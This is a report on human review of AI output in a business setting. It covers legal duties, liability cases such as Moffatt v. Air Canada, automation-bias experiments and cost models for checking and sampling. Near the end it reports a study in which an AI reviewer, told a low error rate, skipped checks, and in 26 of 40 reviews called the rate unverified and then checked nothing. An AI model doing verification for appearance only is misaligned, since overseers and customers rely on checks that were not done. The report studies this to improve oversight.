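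Read literally, the DSK's advice would have someone check each meeting summary before filing it or forwarding it to an absent colleague. One participant could manage this. The advice is hard to apply to a chatbot, because customers see each answer as soon as the system produces it. If the retailer wants its chatbot to tell customers where their orders are, it can reduce the problem by having the software copy the status from the order database, which makes the language model less likely to produce a false one.

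The DSK also wants users to check AI output for discrimination, which can be present even when every fact is right. Its example is an AI tool that analyzes a company's past successful applications and recommends giving preference to men. The DSK advises employers to give staff clear written rules on which tools they may use and for what, with examples of permitted and forbidden uses. It expects that without such rules, employees will use AI on their own initiative and without control.

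The strictest wording comes from a policy that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, wrote for its own staff. The *General Policy for the Use of Generative AI in Administrative Processes* (2025) requires users to review all AI-generated content. A colleague must also review anything meant for publication or for a superior, and the press office checks institutional communications for legal compliance, especially with copyright and other intellectual property rights. The planned uses include transcribing meetings, drafting letters and preparing answers to the public's questions, so they resemble the retailer's.

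For AI that supports sensitive decisions, the AEPD also assesses staff workload to find out whether effective human intervention is possible. Few companies that promise "a human reviews everything" seem to check this. The AEPD states that the policy applies only to itself and doesn't interpret the AI Act. A company can borrow from the policy, but it doesn't prove that the law requires two reviewers for a press release.

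### Professional duties

Some employees have a professional duty to check, whatever tool they use. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with two cases in which lawyers had put non-existent judgments before a court. In one, a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank, the papers cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The client had done the research with the help of AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

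The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. It referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator. The duty is binding even though a private law firm's use of a chatbot for legal research is not high-risk under the AI Act.

The international code of ethics for accountants similarly requires them to decide whether using a technology's output is appropriate for the intended purpose. The code binds accountants through the professional bodies and regulators that have adopted it. At the retailer, such duties might affect the in-house lawyer and the finance director. The employee who answers emails about late sofa deliveries has no such professional code, and the company's own liability matters more for that work.

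### Liability for what a company says

Ordinary consumer law applies to misleading statements whether a person or a machine wrote them. EU law on unfair commercial practices prohibits traders from giving consumers false information that is likely to affect their decisions, and the UK has a similar prohibition in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

The EU's Court of Justice applied the EU rule strictly in 2015, in a case about UPC, a Hungarian cable company. UPC had told a customer the wrong end date for a billing period, and he paid the equivalent of about €18 for service he didn't want. The Court held that giving wrong information to a single consumer can be a misleading practice, even if the trader didn't intend to mislead and the consumer could have found the right answer himself. An employee made that mistake, but the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot's mistake.

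The best-known case about a chatbot involved Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to look for a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, the airline offered reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets to Toronto and back for more than C$1,600 and applied for a partial refund within days.

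Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with this policy. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada was liable for negligent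 misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. Air Canada didn't explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used generative AI. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and an EU or UK court could easily reach the same result under its own law. For the retailer, the sum would be trivial in one case, but not if its chatbot gave 2,000 customers the same wrong answer about returns.

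The regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar conclusion the same month. A business information website had used software to process official notices and had wrongly reported that a company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The court held the site's operator directly responsible. The operator had chosen to publish automatically, so the lack of human involvement didn't excuse it from liability.

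**Deloitte's invented references.** Employees can also pass on AI errors in work that a client has paid for. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a report that contained invented references, for a fee of about A$440,000. The report, which the department published in July, reviewed the government's system for penalizing jobseekers who miss their obligations.

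Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found around 20 errors in the report. It cited works that did not exist, some of them attributed to real scholars, and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. After the *Australian Financial Review* reported the errors, the department published a corrected version in October that removed the false references and the quotation. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the work.

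Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, about A$98,000, or a little over a fifth of the total. It accepted that some footnotes and references were wrong but did not publicly blame the AI for them. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but a reader who finds that a quotation from a judge was made up has little reason to trust the paragraphs that rely on it.

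A few weeks later, Deloitte's Canadian firm faced similar questions about a health staffing plan that had cost the province of Newfoundland and Labrador nearly C$1.6 million. A local news outlet, *The Independent*, found at least four false citations in it. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and it stood by its recommendations.

The Australian government got its money back without needing an AI-specific law. The dispute was between a supplier and a client that had received defective work. The retailer could be on either side of such a dispute. If it pays an agency to write its sustainability report, the contract can require a named person to open every cited source and confirm that it supports the claim. If it writes the report itself with AI, its own staff have to do that work, because a false claim about certified timber can mislead customers even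 if nobody at the company knew it was false.

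## How well do people catch mistakes in AI output?

Most British firms that use AI say that somebody checks what it produces. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covered 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025. Interviewers asked for the person in charge of technology. Of the 700 businesses that used AI, 67% reported "significant input or checking", 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none.

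The 84% in the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), is the sum of the first two groups. It excludes firms that check a little, so it isn't inflated in that respect. A bigger problem is that the survey answers combine "input" with "checking". A manager whose staff write careful prompts and then copy out the result without checking it could honestly have chosen "significant".

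The researchers also held 100 longer interviews. Most businesses said that a person always reviewed AI output, but they usually left the review to whoever had used the tool. Only a few had a set procedure, typically a checklist. One large company used ChatGPT to save time and said, "There is no oversight required." The survey also doesn't cover AI that employees use without telling their employer.

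Members of the public report similar habits. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered the question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. But people can check often and still miss many mistakes, so to measure how well checking works, researchers have to plant known mistakes and count how many of them people find.

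### Why AI text is hard to check

Reviewers miss mistakes partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias among pathologists, traces the concept to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. It also describes a strict way to measure the bias by counting only the cases where someone first judges correctly alone and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. This excludes mistakes the person would have made without the machine. The method is hard to use in an office because an employee who asks AI for a draft usually hasn't written one first.

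Psychologists distinguish between accepting a wrong output and missing something that the machine left out. Suppose the furniture retailer's meeting assistant writes that a supplier will deliver on 12 May, when the supplier said 21 May. A reviewer can find this mistake by checking each sentence of the summary against the transcript. But suppose the summary omits the finance director's objection to the order. No sentence in it is wrong, so rereading the summary won't reveal the omission. The reviewer has to start from the transcript, or from memory, and check that the summary includes everything important.

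Fluency makes both kinds of mistake harder to notice, because readers often take good spelling, clear structure and a confident tone as signs that the writer took care. A language model can also add citations. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, point out that an unverified research summary can now look much like a verified one.

Some readers notice when polished writing lacks substance. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which academic peer reviewers often judged AI-assisted papers to be more polished but less substantive, even though they were often wrong about whether the writers had used AI. Peer reviewers know their subject and expect to find faults, while a sales manager skimming meeting minutes has less reason to look for them.

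### An experiment with company emissions figures

The largest of these experiments closely resembles work the retailer has to do for its sustainability report. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers in the US ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures by hand, so they knew which ones were wrong.

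The first three tables served to create a good or bad first impression, and the researchers scored only the other seven. Four of those seven suggestions were wrong. Participants judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly, and their success depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share caught | What the reviewer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% | Compare two numbers |
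| Real number from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% | Read the table's labels |
| Number that breaks the rules on which emissions count | 31% | Understand the rules |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. Just 21% of participants accepted one correct suggestion, which only someone who knew the difference between two methods of counting emissions from electricity could recognize as correct. Reviewers who are good at comparing but bad at judging, as these were, would probably catch a mistyped tonnage in the retailer's report but could easily approve a figure that omits the emissions from one of its warehouses.

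The researchers also varied how much effort a correction took. Half the participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right value. The second group marked fewer suggestions as wrong and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, cites this experiment in its discussion of automation bias.

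The group that had to enter a value rejected fewer correct suggestions as well as fewer wrong ones. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object, whether or not they were right. If missed errors are a company's main worry, it makes sense to let reviewers flag a problem with one click and have somebody else fix it, but the company should then expect more false alarms.

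Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds respectively. Total time on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, though slower participants did somewhat better once the researchers controlled for other factors. A manager can therefore learn little about what a reviewer noticed from the length of the review alone.

### Letters and summaries

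Approving a letter, unlike extracting a number, usually has no single right answer. The closest match to the retailer's draft replies comes from medicine, where some hospitals use AI to draft doctors' answers to patients' messages. The PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

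According to a summary by the medical reference service Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. With so few doctors and only four errors, the exact rate is uncertain, and medical errors may be harder to spot than a wrong delivery date. But the doctors were qualified and were doing a familiar kind of task, and a customer service employee will often know less about the case than a doctor does.

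*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 77 people did a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot designed to give plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often skipped understanding the task and pasted in whole paragraphs. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. The more careful users made sure they understood the task and went through the material in finer detail. This doesn't show that these habits caused the better results, since careful people may have the habits and also do better for other reasons.

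Requiring people to approve AI output doesn't guarantee that they check it. Islam and colleagues built a tool that helps researchers review scientific literature and required users to approve the AI's work at three points before continuing. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, answered a questionnaire. When asked how much they trusted the AI's summaries without additional human checking, 35% chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Those who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust unchecked summaries more.

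The study measured attitudes rather than missed errors, and the average answer was a lukewarm 3.02. It had no comparison group without approval steps, so it can't show whether the steps made people more or less trusting. It does show that some users go through several compulsory checks and still see little need for checking. For the retailer, a log showing that an employee clicked "approve" on every draft would be weak evidence that the employee had read them.

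### Evidence that review helps

Participants judged the emissions tables correctly about 67% of the time, although most were working quickly for a fee of £1.95 and had no stake in the outcome. If they had accepted every AI suggestion, they would have been right on only three of the seven scored tables, or 43%. This is probably the most direct evidence here that human review improves on unchecked output, at least when the AI makes many mistakes and the reviewer can see the source.

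Much more research has examined the broader question of whether people and AI do better together than apart. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from earlier experiments, mostly with AI that was not generative. People with AI did better than people alone but worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers combined 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, using AI agents for nearly all of the searching and data extraction.

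Each result is given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. A *g* of 0.5 means that one group's average is half a standard deviation above the other's.

| Comparison | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

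If scores follow a bell curve, the 0.53 means the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people working without it. The −0.35 is based on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Its margin of error is −0.52 to −0.18, which includes the 2024 figure, so the results don't show that teamwork has got worse.

The negative figure counts against the assumption that adding a person can only help. If the retailer's software copies table dimensions from the manufacturer's data more reliably than its staff do, an employee who "corrects" them from memory will make the catalogue worse. But the figure doesn't mean that human review is harmful. The experiments cover many ways of working with AI besides checking finished output, and "the better of the two" is a demanding benchmark, since a company often doesn't know in advance whether its employee or its software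 will do better on a given task.

People and AI did better when they divided the work between them. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory, because the experiments in which they did so may also have differed in other ways. Still, the finding fits the results for the emissions tables. Software could compare the digits, and the employee could check whether the figure covers the right warehouses.

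### Making people think before they accept

Researchers have tried to reduce automation bias with "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people stop and think before they can accept an output. One version has people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues found that such features reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

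Deciding before seeing the AI's answer suits a choice such as whether to accept a refund claim. It suits a draft letter less well, because an employee who first works out everything the letter should say has done much of the writing. A version that takes less effort could work for meetings, where a participant notes the main decisions from memory before opening the AI's summary. This might be a good way to catch omissions, but the idea is only extrapolated from the research on decisions.

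In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested such prompts on office writing. They gave 214 people, mostly in the UK, five tasks, including tidying the minutes of a council meeting and summarising a news article. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans each contained one planted error, which carried over into the draft. For example, the plan for the minutes lacked an essential step.

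Before giving their final verdict, one group of participants had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan. A second group had to imagine what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than the "what if" group, but its difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Doing both exercises brought no clear benefit either.

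The prompts did not significantly increase the mental load that participants reported. Participants found the "what if" prompt more helpful, although it performed worse. A company that chooses its review process based on staff preference could easily pick the less effective one.

Another reason for caution is that Ghosh and colleagues got conflicting results when they used a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and tasks. In that model, the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy instead of the highest, and people did better, not worse, on the tasks with errors. A mix-up in how right and wrong answers were coded could explain both reversals, but the paper doesn't report one. Until someone repeats the experiment, a company shouldn't count on this prompt to improve its reviews.

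### Making checks easier

Linking each claim to its source should help, because the reviewer no longer has to search for the evidence. The emissions experiment supports this indirectly. The source table was on the same screen as the AI's figure, and participants caught about four in five of the errors they could find by comparing the two. Kelley and colleagues also list several experimental interfaces that warn users about doubtful passages or guide them through verification. They report that these often improved error detection, speed or users' opinion of the tool.

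Links to sources help readers check what a text says, but are much less help in noticing what it leaves out. A citation can also make a false claim look more credible to a reader who doesn't open it. In the retailer's meeting summaries, a timestamp beside each task would let Ben check in seconds whether he promised to call the supplier, but only if he clicked on it.

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps for AI to explain its answers. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance or even increased it, because people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. These findings can both be true, since people may do better work overall with explanations and still accept wrong answers too readily.

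### Planted errors, training and incentives

A company could plant a few deliberate mistakes in the queue to keep its reviewers alert. The emissions experiment tested something similar. Half the participants began with three wrong suggestions and half with three right ones, and the two groups judged the next seven about equally well. But they apparently got no feedback on the first three, so some may not have noticed that anything was wrong. Planting errors might work better if the company told reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed. The company would also need to make sure that no planted error reached a customer.

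Visible errors make people less willing to use a tool. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool that drew diagrams and got one, three or five out of ten wrong. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

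A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth $0.45 per attempt in this game, and one that succeeds half the time is worth $0.25. Bids fell by only 6 cents, although the value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, so they had reason to doubt that they would match the success rate they had seen, but they still seem to have lowered their bids too little.

The researchers had expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but found no significant difference ($0.23 against $0.25). If this applies to office work, a chatbot that fails at something simple won't necessarily make employees more suspicious of its other answers. But the experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not whether people who had seen more errors became better at finding them.

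Participants in the emissions experiment received a short tutorial with examples, yet most missed the errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. Time spent on the tutorial was unrelated to accuracy. These results are only weak evidence about proper training, which might take days and use the company's own mistakes as examples. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier describe the science on the causes of automation bias and its remedies as still uncertain. Reminding people that AI makes mistakes is easy, but Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked such general warnings and responded better to guidance on checking the results.

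**Money and accountability.** Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus, more than a third of the basic fee, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because people were already trying their best or thought they had little chance of winning. A small prize in an online experiment is a poor test of accountability at work, where an employee may have to explain a wrong letter to the customer who received it. Bengio and colleagues include accountability among the factors that can affect automation bias.

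Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than money in the emissions experiment. Some participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and the more sceptical among them were more accurate. They caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes at random, so some other trait that goes with scepticism may explain the greater accuracy. Still, the employee who pushed hardest for a new AI tool may not be the best person to check its output.

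### Do the results apply to routine work?

Many experiments use online workers who will never see the consequences of their answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, or experts doing tasks outside their normal work. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. This suggests that the problem is smaller in practice than in the laboratory, though the doctors who missed errors in draft replies were also experts doing a familiar task.

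Evidence from live use of AI-drafted replies is more encouraging about reviewers' effort. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real pilots doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use, so they evidently weren't approving everything without reading it. But the pilots can't show how many mistakes the doctors missed, because nobody planted errors in real patients' messages.

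Checking drafts carefully takes time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a live trial in which doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and the same time replying, and wrote longer replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analysed 146,000 conversations and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. A busy employee who notices this has an incentive to edit less. It isn't clear how time pressure affects the quality of review, since *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced that reliance.

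The biggest difference between these experiments and an office is probably how often the AI is wrong. More than half of the scored emissions figures were wrong, as were four of the 18 draft replies to patients. An employee who finds one mistake in a hundred drafts has much less reason to stay alert, and could well catch a smaller share of errors than participants did in the experiments.

When errors are rare, reviewers' own mistakes also matter more. Suppose the retailer's software extracts 100 figures for the sustainability report and gets 95 right. A reviewer who catches four of the five errors has done well by the standards of these experiments. But if the reviewer also wrongly changes one in twenty of the correct figures, that adds about five new errors, and the report ends up with about six errors instead of five. In a letter, an unnecessary edit usually wastes only a little time. With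 figures, it is safer for the reviewer to flag a suspected error and change the number only after someone has checked it against the source.

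## How much review does a low-risk use need?

For low-risk work, a company can mostly decide for itself how much AI output its staff check. Checking everything costs money and still leaves errors, because reviewers miss some and introduce others. According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), lower-risk processing may justify lighter oversight, but a system that needs frequent human intervention isn't ready for use. If employees have to correct every third draft, a better tool would probably help the company more than extra reviewers would.

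### Five levels of review

| Level | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | Any error the reviewer notices, before it does harm | Errors that are hard to see, such as omissions |
| Review of flagged cases | Errors of a kind that the flagging rule or software recognises | Everything without a flag |
| Sample review | How often the system errs, and its common mistakes | Most individual errors, and rare kinds of error |
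| Monitoring of totals and complaints | Sudden changes, and errors that people notice and report | Errors that nobody notices or bothers to report |
| No review | Only what somebody happens to mention | Nearly everything else |

A company can, and usually should, combine these levels. For example, flags can come from a fixed rule, such as "hold any draft that mentions money or an injury", or from a second AI system that checks the first. Using a second system is cheap. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists output from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, at $40 per million tokens (fragments of text). At that price, a check that generates 1,000 tokens would cost about four cents, plus a little for reading the draft.

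AI checkers also miss errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so using more than one helps. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which human readers also find hard to notice. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the test doesn't show how much staff time they would waste.

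Ordinary review of some unflagged cases can catch some of the errors that the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI detected a relatively small share of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if unflagged cases could also get an ordinary review. When the AI detected all of the detectable errors, the figures rose only to 21 and 27, because it could not detect some kinds of error at all. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but any company that reads only flagged drafts will also miss the errors its AI doesn't flag.

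The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a different weakness of sample review. It happens after the output has taken effect, so it may find harm without preventing it, and it does nothing for people whose cases aren't in the sample. It can also miss a problem that affects a small group. If 2% of the furniture retailer's customers write in Polish and the chatbot serves them badly, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain about two of theirs. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, and more checking where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Spot checks don't meet the legal standard for significant decisions about people.

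Complaints give a biased picture of a system's errors. A customer who receives a refund of €90 instead of €60 may keep quiet, and one who is wrongly told that the return period is over may believe it. The overpayment should eventually show up in the retailer's refund totals, but the false statement about the return period may not show up anywhere. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot describes customers' rights correctly.

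### What should decide the level

The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), like the AI Act, combines likelihood with severity, but its matrix rates a "very significant" harm as a very high risk even when it is unlikely. This approach is sensible for a furniture shop. Most wrong answers about a wardrobe are harmless, but a wrong answer about how to fix it to the wall could lead to a child being injured. The shop should not let AI answer such questions unsupervised, however rarely it gets them wrong.

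Whether an error can be undone also matters a great deal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, treats reversibility as the most important of five criteria for letting a machine act alone. The other four are the severity of the harm, the time available for review, whether the result can be checked independently, and the chance that an adversary could manipulate the input. The retailer can correct a product description in a minute, perhaps before anyone has relied on it. It can't recall an email, but a prompt correction may arrive before the customer acts on the mistake.

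A company also needs to ask who bears the loss. If a wrong reply costs the retailer €10 in staff time and the customer €30, a retailer that counts only the €10 will do too little review. The same problem exists inside a company when one employee saves time by not checking a summary and a colleague spends an afternoon acting on an error in it.

Recipients can sometimes catch errors themselves. People who attended a meeting can tell that a summary assigns Ben's task to Anna, but a colleague who was absent can't. A customer can see that a reply is about the wrong sofa, but may not know that the reply misstates their right to return the sofa. The company should focus its checks on errors that recipients can't spot.

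When a tool produces many outputs, approving each one takes a lot of time, but checking a sample becomes more useful because one faulty instruction can produce the same mistake in thousands of outputs. If the catalogue tool mixes up width and depth in a tenth of its descriptions, a small sample will almost certainly reveal the error.

These factors suggest that the retailer should review each use differently. Participants can correct routine meeting summaries, and one of them can check a summary before it goes to absent colleagues or into a permanent file. The chatbot can give fixed, lawyer-approved answers about customers' rights, while staff review a sample of its other conversations. Software can compare catalogue dimensions with the manufacturer's data. The sustainability report appears once a year and contains claims that readers can't verify, so the retailer should check every figure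 and source in it.

### A worked example: draft replies to customers

Checking a draft pays for itself when:

**error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review**

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 3% of the retailer's AI-drafted replies contain an error that matters, that an employee who checks them catches 60% of these errors, and that each error that reaches a customer causes an average loss of €40 to the customer and the company together. Checking one draft then saves:

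0.03 × 0.60 × €40 = €0.72

A two-minute check costs €1.00 if an employee's time costs €30 an hour. Checking every draft therefore loses 28 cents per draft. Checking would pay only if the average loss were above about €56 (€1.00 ÷ (0.03 × 0.60) = €55.56).

A business that looks only at the average cost of an error may miss a better option. Suppose the tool drafts 2,000 replies a month, 200 of which concern refunds or damage. An error in one of these 200 costs €220 and an error in any other reply costs €20, so the average is still €40.

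| Replies checked each month | Saving per check | Cost per check | Net result for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | €0.72 | €1.00 | −€560 |
| The 200 about refunds or damage | €3.96 | €1.00 | +€592 |
| The 1,800 others | €0.36 | €1.00 | −€1,152 |

The retailer does best to check the 200 replies about money and send the rest unread, except perhaps for a monthly sample. A simple keyword rule can sort most of the messages, though it will miss a customer who asks for a refund without using the word. Refusing a refund may also count as a significant decision, in which case the law may require a person's involvement regardless of the calculation.

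The formula leaves out the time it takes to correct an error and the harm done when a reviewer changes something that was right. It also treats review as all or nothing, though a shorter check can be worthwhile where a full one isn't. If an employee spends 20 seconds comparing only the delivery date with the order, at a cost of 17 cents, and this catches 30% of the errors in ordinary replies, the check saves an average of 18 cents, one cent more than it costs.

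Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a reviewer should keep checking a draft. The model assumes that the draft contains at most one important error. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/κ), so each extra minute adds less to that chance. An error takes up *R* minutes if the reviewer finds and repairs it, and *c* minutes if it escapes. Another minute of review is worthwhile only while the chance that an undiscovered error remains is above κ/(*c* − *R*). With κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, that threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

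A rational reviewer therefore stops checking when the remaining risk reaches 0.85%, whether the tool's error rate is 10% or 2%. The better tool saves checking time, but customers receive about as many errors. Skipping review makes sense only when the tool's own error rate is below that threshold, and below it a better tool also means fewer errors for customers. The exact result depends on assumptions about how people search. The more robust practical lesson is that making errors easier to find can reduce both checking time and the number of errors that reach customers.

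Review also limits how much time AI can save. Lijo uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, in which an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. Even if AI produced perfect drafts instantly, a company that reviewed each one at that pace could work at most 3.7 times as fast.

### How large a sample?

Sampling won't stop most errors, but it lets the retailer check the 3% error rate used in its calculation. If 3% of replies are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* replies contains no error is 0.97^*n*. For 99 replies this is just under 5%, so a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

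A sample large enough to find one error may still give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the retailer finds three errors in 99 replies, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 9%. At the top of that range, even ordinary replies would all be worth checking, because their break-even error rate is about 8%. The retailer can narrow the range by combining several months of samples, as long as the tool hasn't changed over those months.

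The calculation also assumes that the reviewer finds every error in the sample. A reviewer who catches only 60% would need to check 165 replies for the same 95% chance. It therefore makes sense to spend more time on a sampled reply than on an ordinary check, and to compare it with the order record and the company's policy. The EDPS gives a 10% sample of the system's logs as an example, but precision depends mainly on the number of items sampled and hardly at all on the percentage. Ten per cent of 200 replies is 20, which is too few to learn much about rare errors.

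The replies to be reviewed need to be selected at random. If a team leader picks replies that look interesting, or only those that led to complaints, the results may be useful for training but can't show how often the tool is wrong.

Lijo gives a rule for the reverse case, in which a company wants to stop checking altogether. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some limit *q*, the company needs about 3/*q* careful checks in a row without an error. For the limit of 0.85%, this means 352 clean drafts. At the retailer's average loss of €40, review costs more than it saves once the error rate is below about 4.2%, and using that as the limit requires 71 clean drafts. A tool with a true error rate of 3%, which is below that limit, would pass the 71-draft test only about one time in nine, so a company with a decent but imperfect tool needs a larger sample and must allow for some errors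 in it.

### Where the error rate comes from

Published benchmarks are a poor substitute for such a sample. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the firm updated in October 2026, tests AI models on factual questions about business, law, health and other subjects. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer.

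A model's guessing rate can be much higher than the share of all questions it answers wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading model, had the highest accuracy at its maximum setting, answering 79% of questions correctly. Its net score (correct minus wrong answers) was 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly. Its guessing rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, was therefore roughly 57%. A manager who put 57% into the formula instead of 12% would overestimate the value of review almost fivefold.

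A model can achieve a low guessing rate by declining most questions, so a low rate doesn't prove that a tool is good. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rates, both 4%, but the very small model LFM3-1.7B came third with 8%. Declining most questions may suit a chatbot that can pass customers to an employee, but a tool that drafts replies would save little work if it did the same.

Even the 12% figure is a poor guide to errors in the retailer's draft replies, because the benchmark tests factual recall, whereas a drafting tool can read the order and the returns policy. Lijo had a small AI model write 140 briefs with financial figures from company filings, and none contained an error. Even if each brief counts as an independent test, that result only shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2.1%. It also applies to one well-defined task with clear sources, which is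 simpler than answering an angry email about three orders at once.

A reviewer with a wrong belief about the error rate can miss errors. In another part of the same study, Lijo gave an AI reviewer 40 briefs with nine figures each and planted a wrong figure in 30% of them. Told the true rate, the reviewer found every error. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. The test used one AI model with the costs of checking written into its instructions, so people may behave differently. But a company that uses AI to check AI should be careful about telling the checker how accurate the first system is.

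The company should also measure again whenever the vendor changes the model, the retailer changes its policies or the tool starts to handle new kinds of message. A sample taken in spring may not be representative of the Christmas rush.

### Does a high approval rate prove rubber-stamping?

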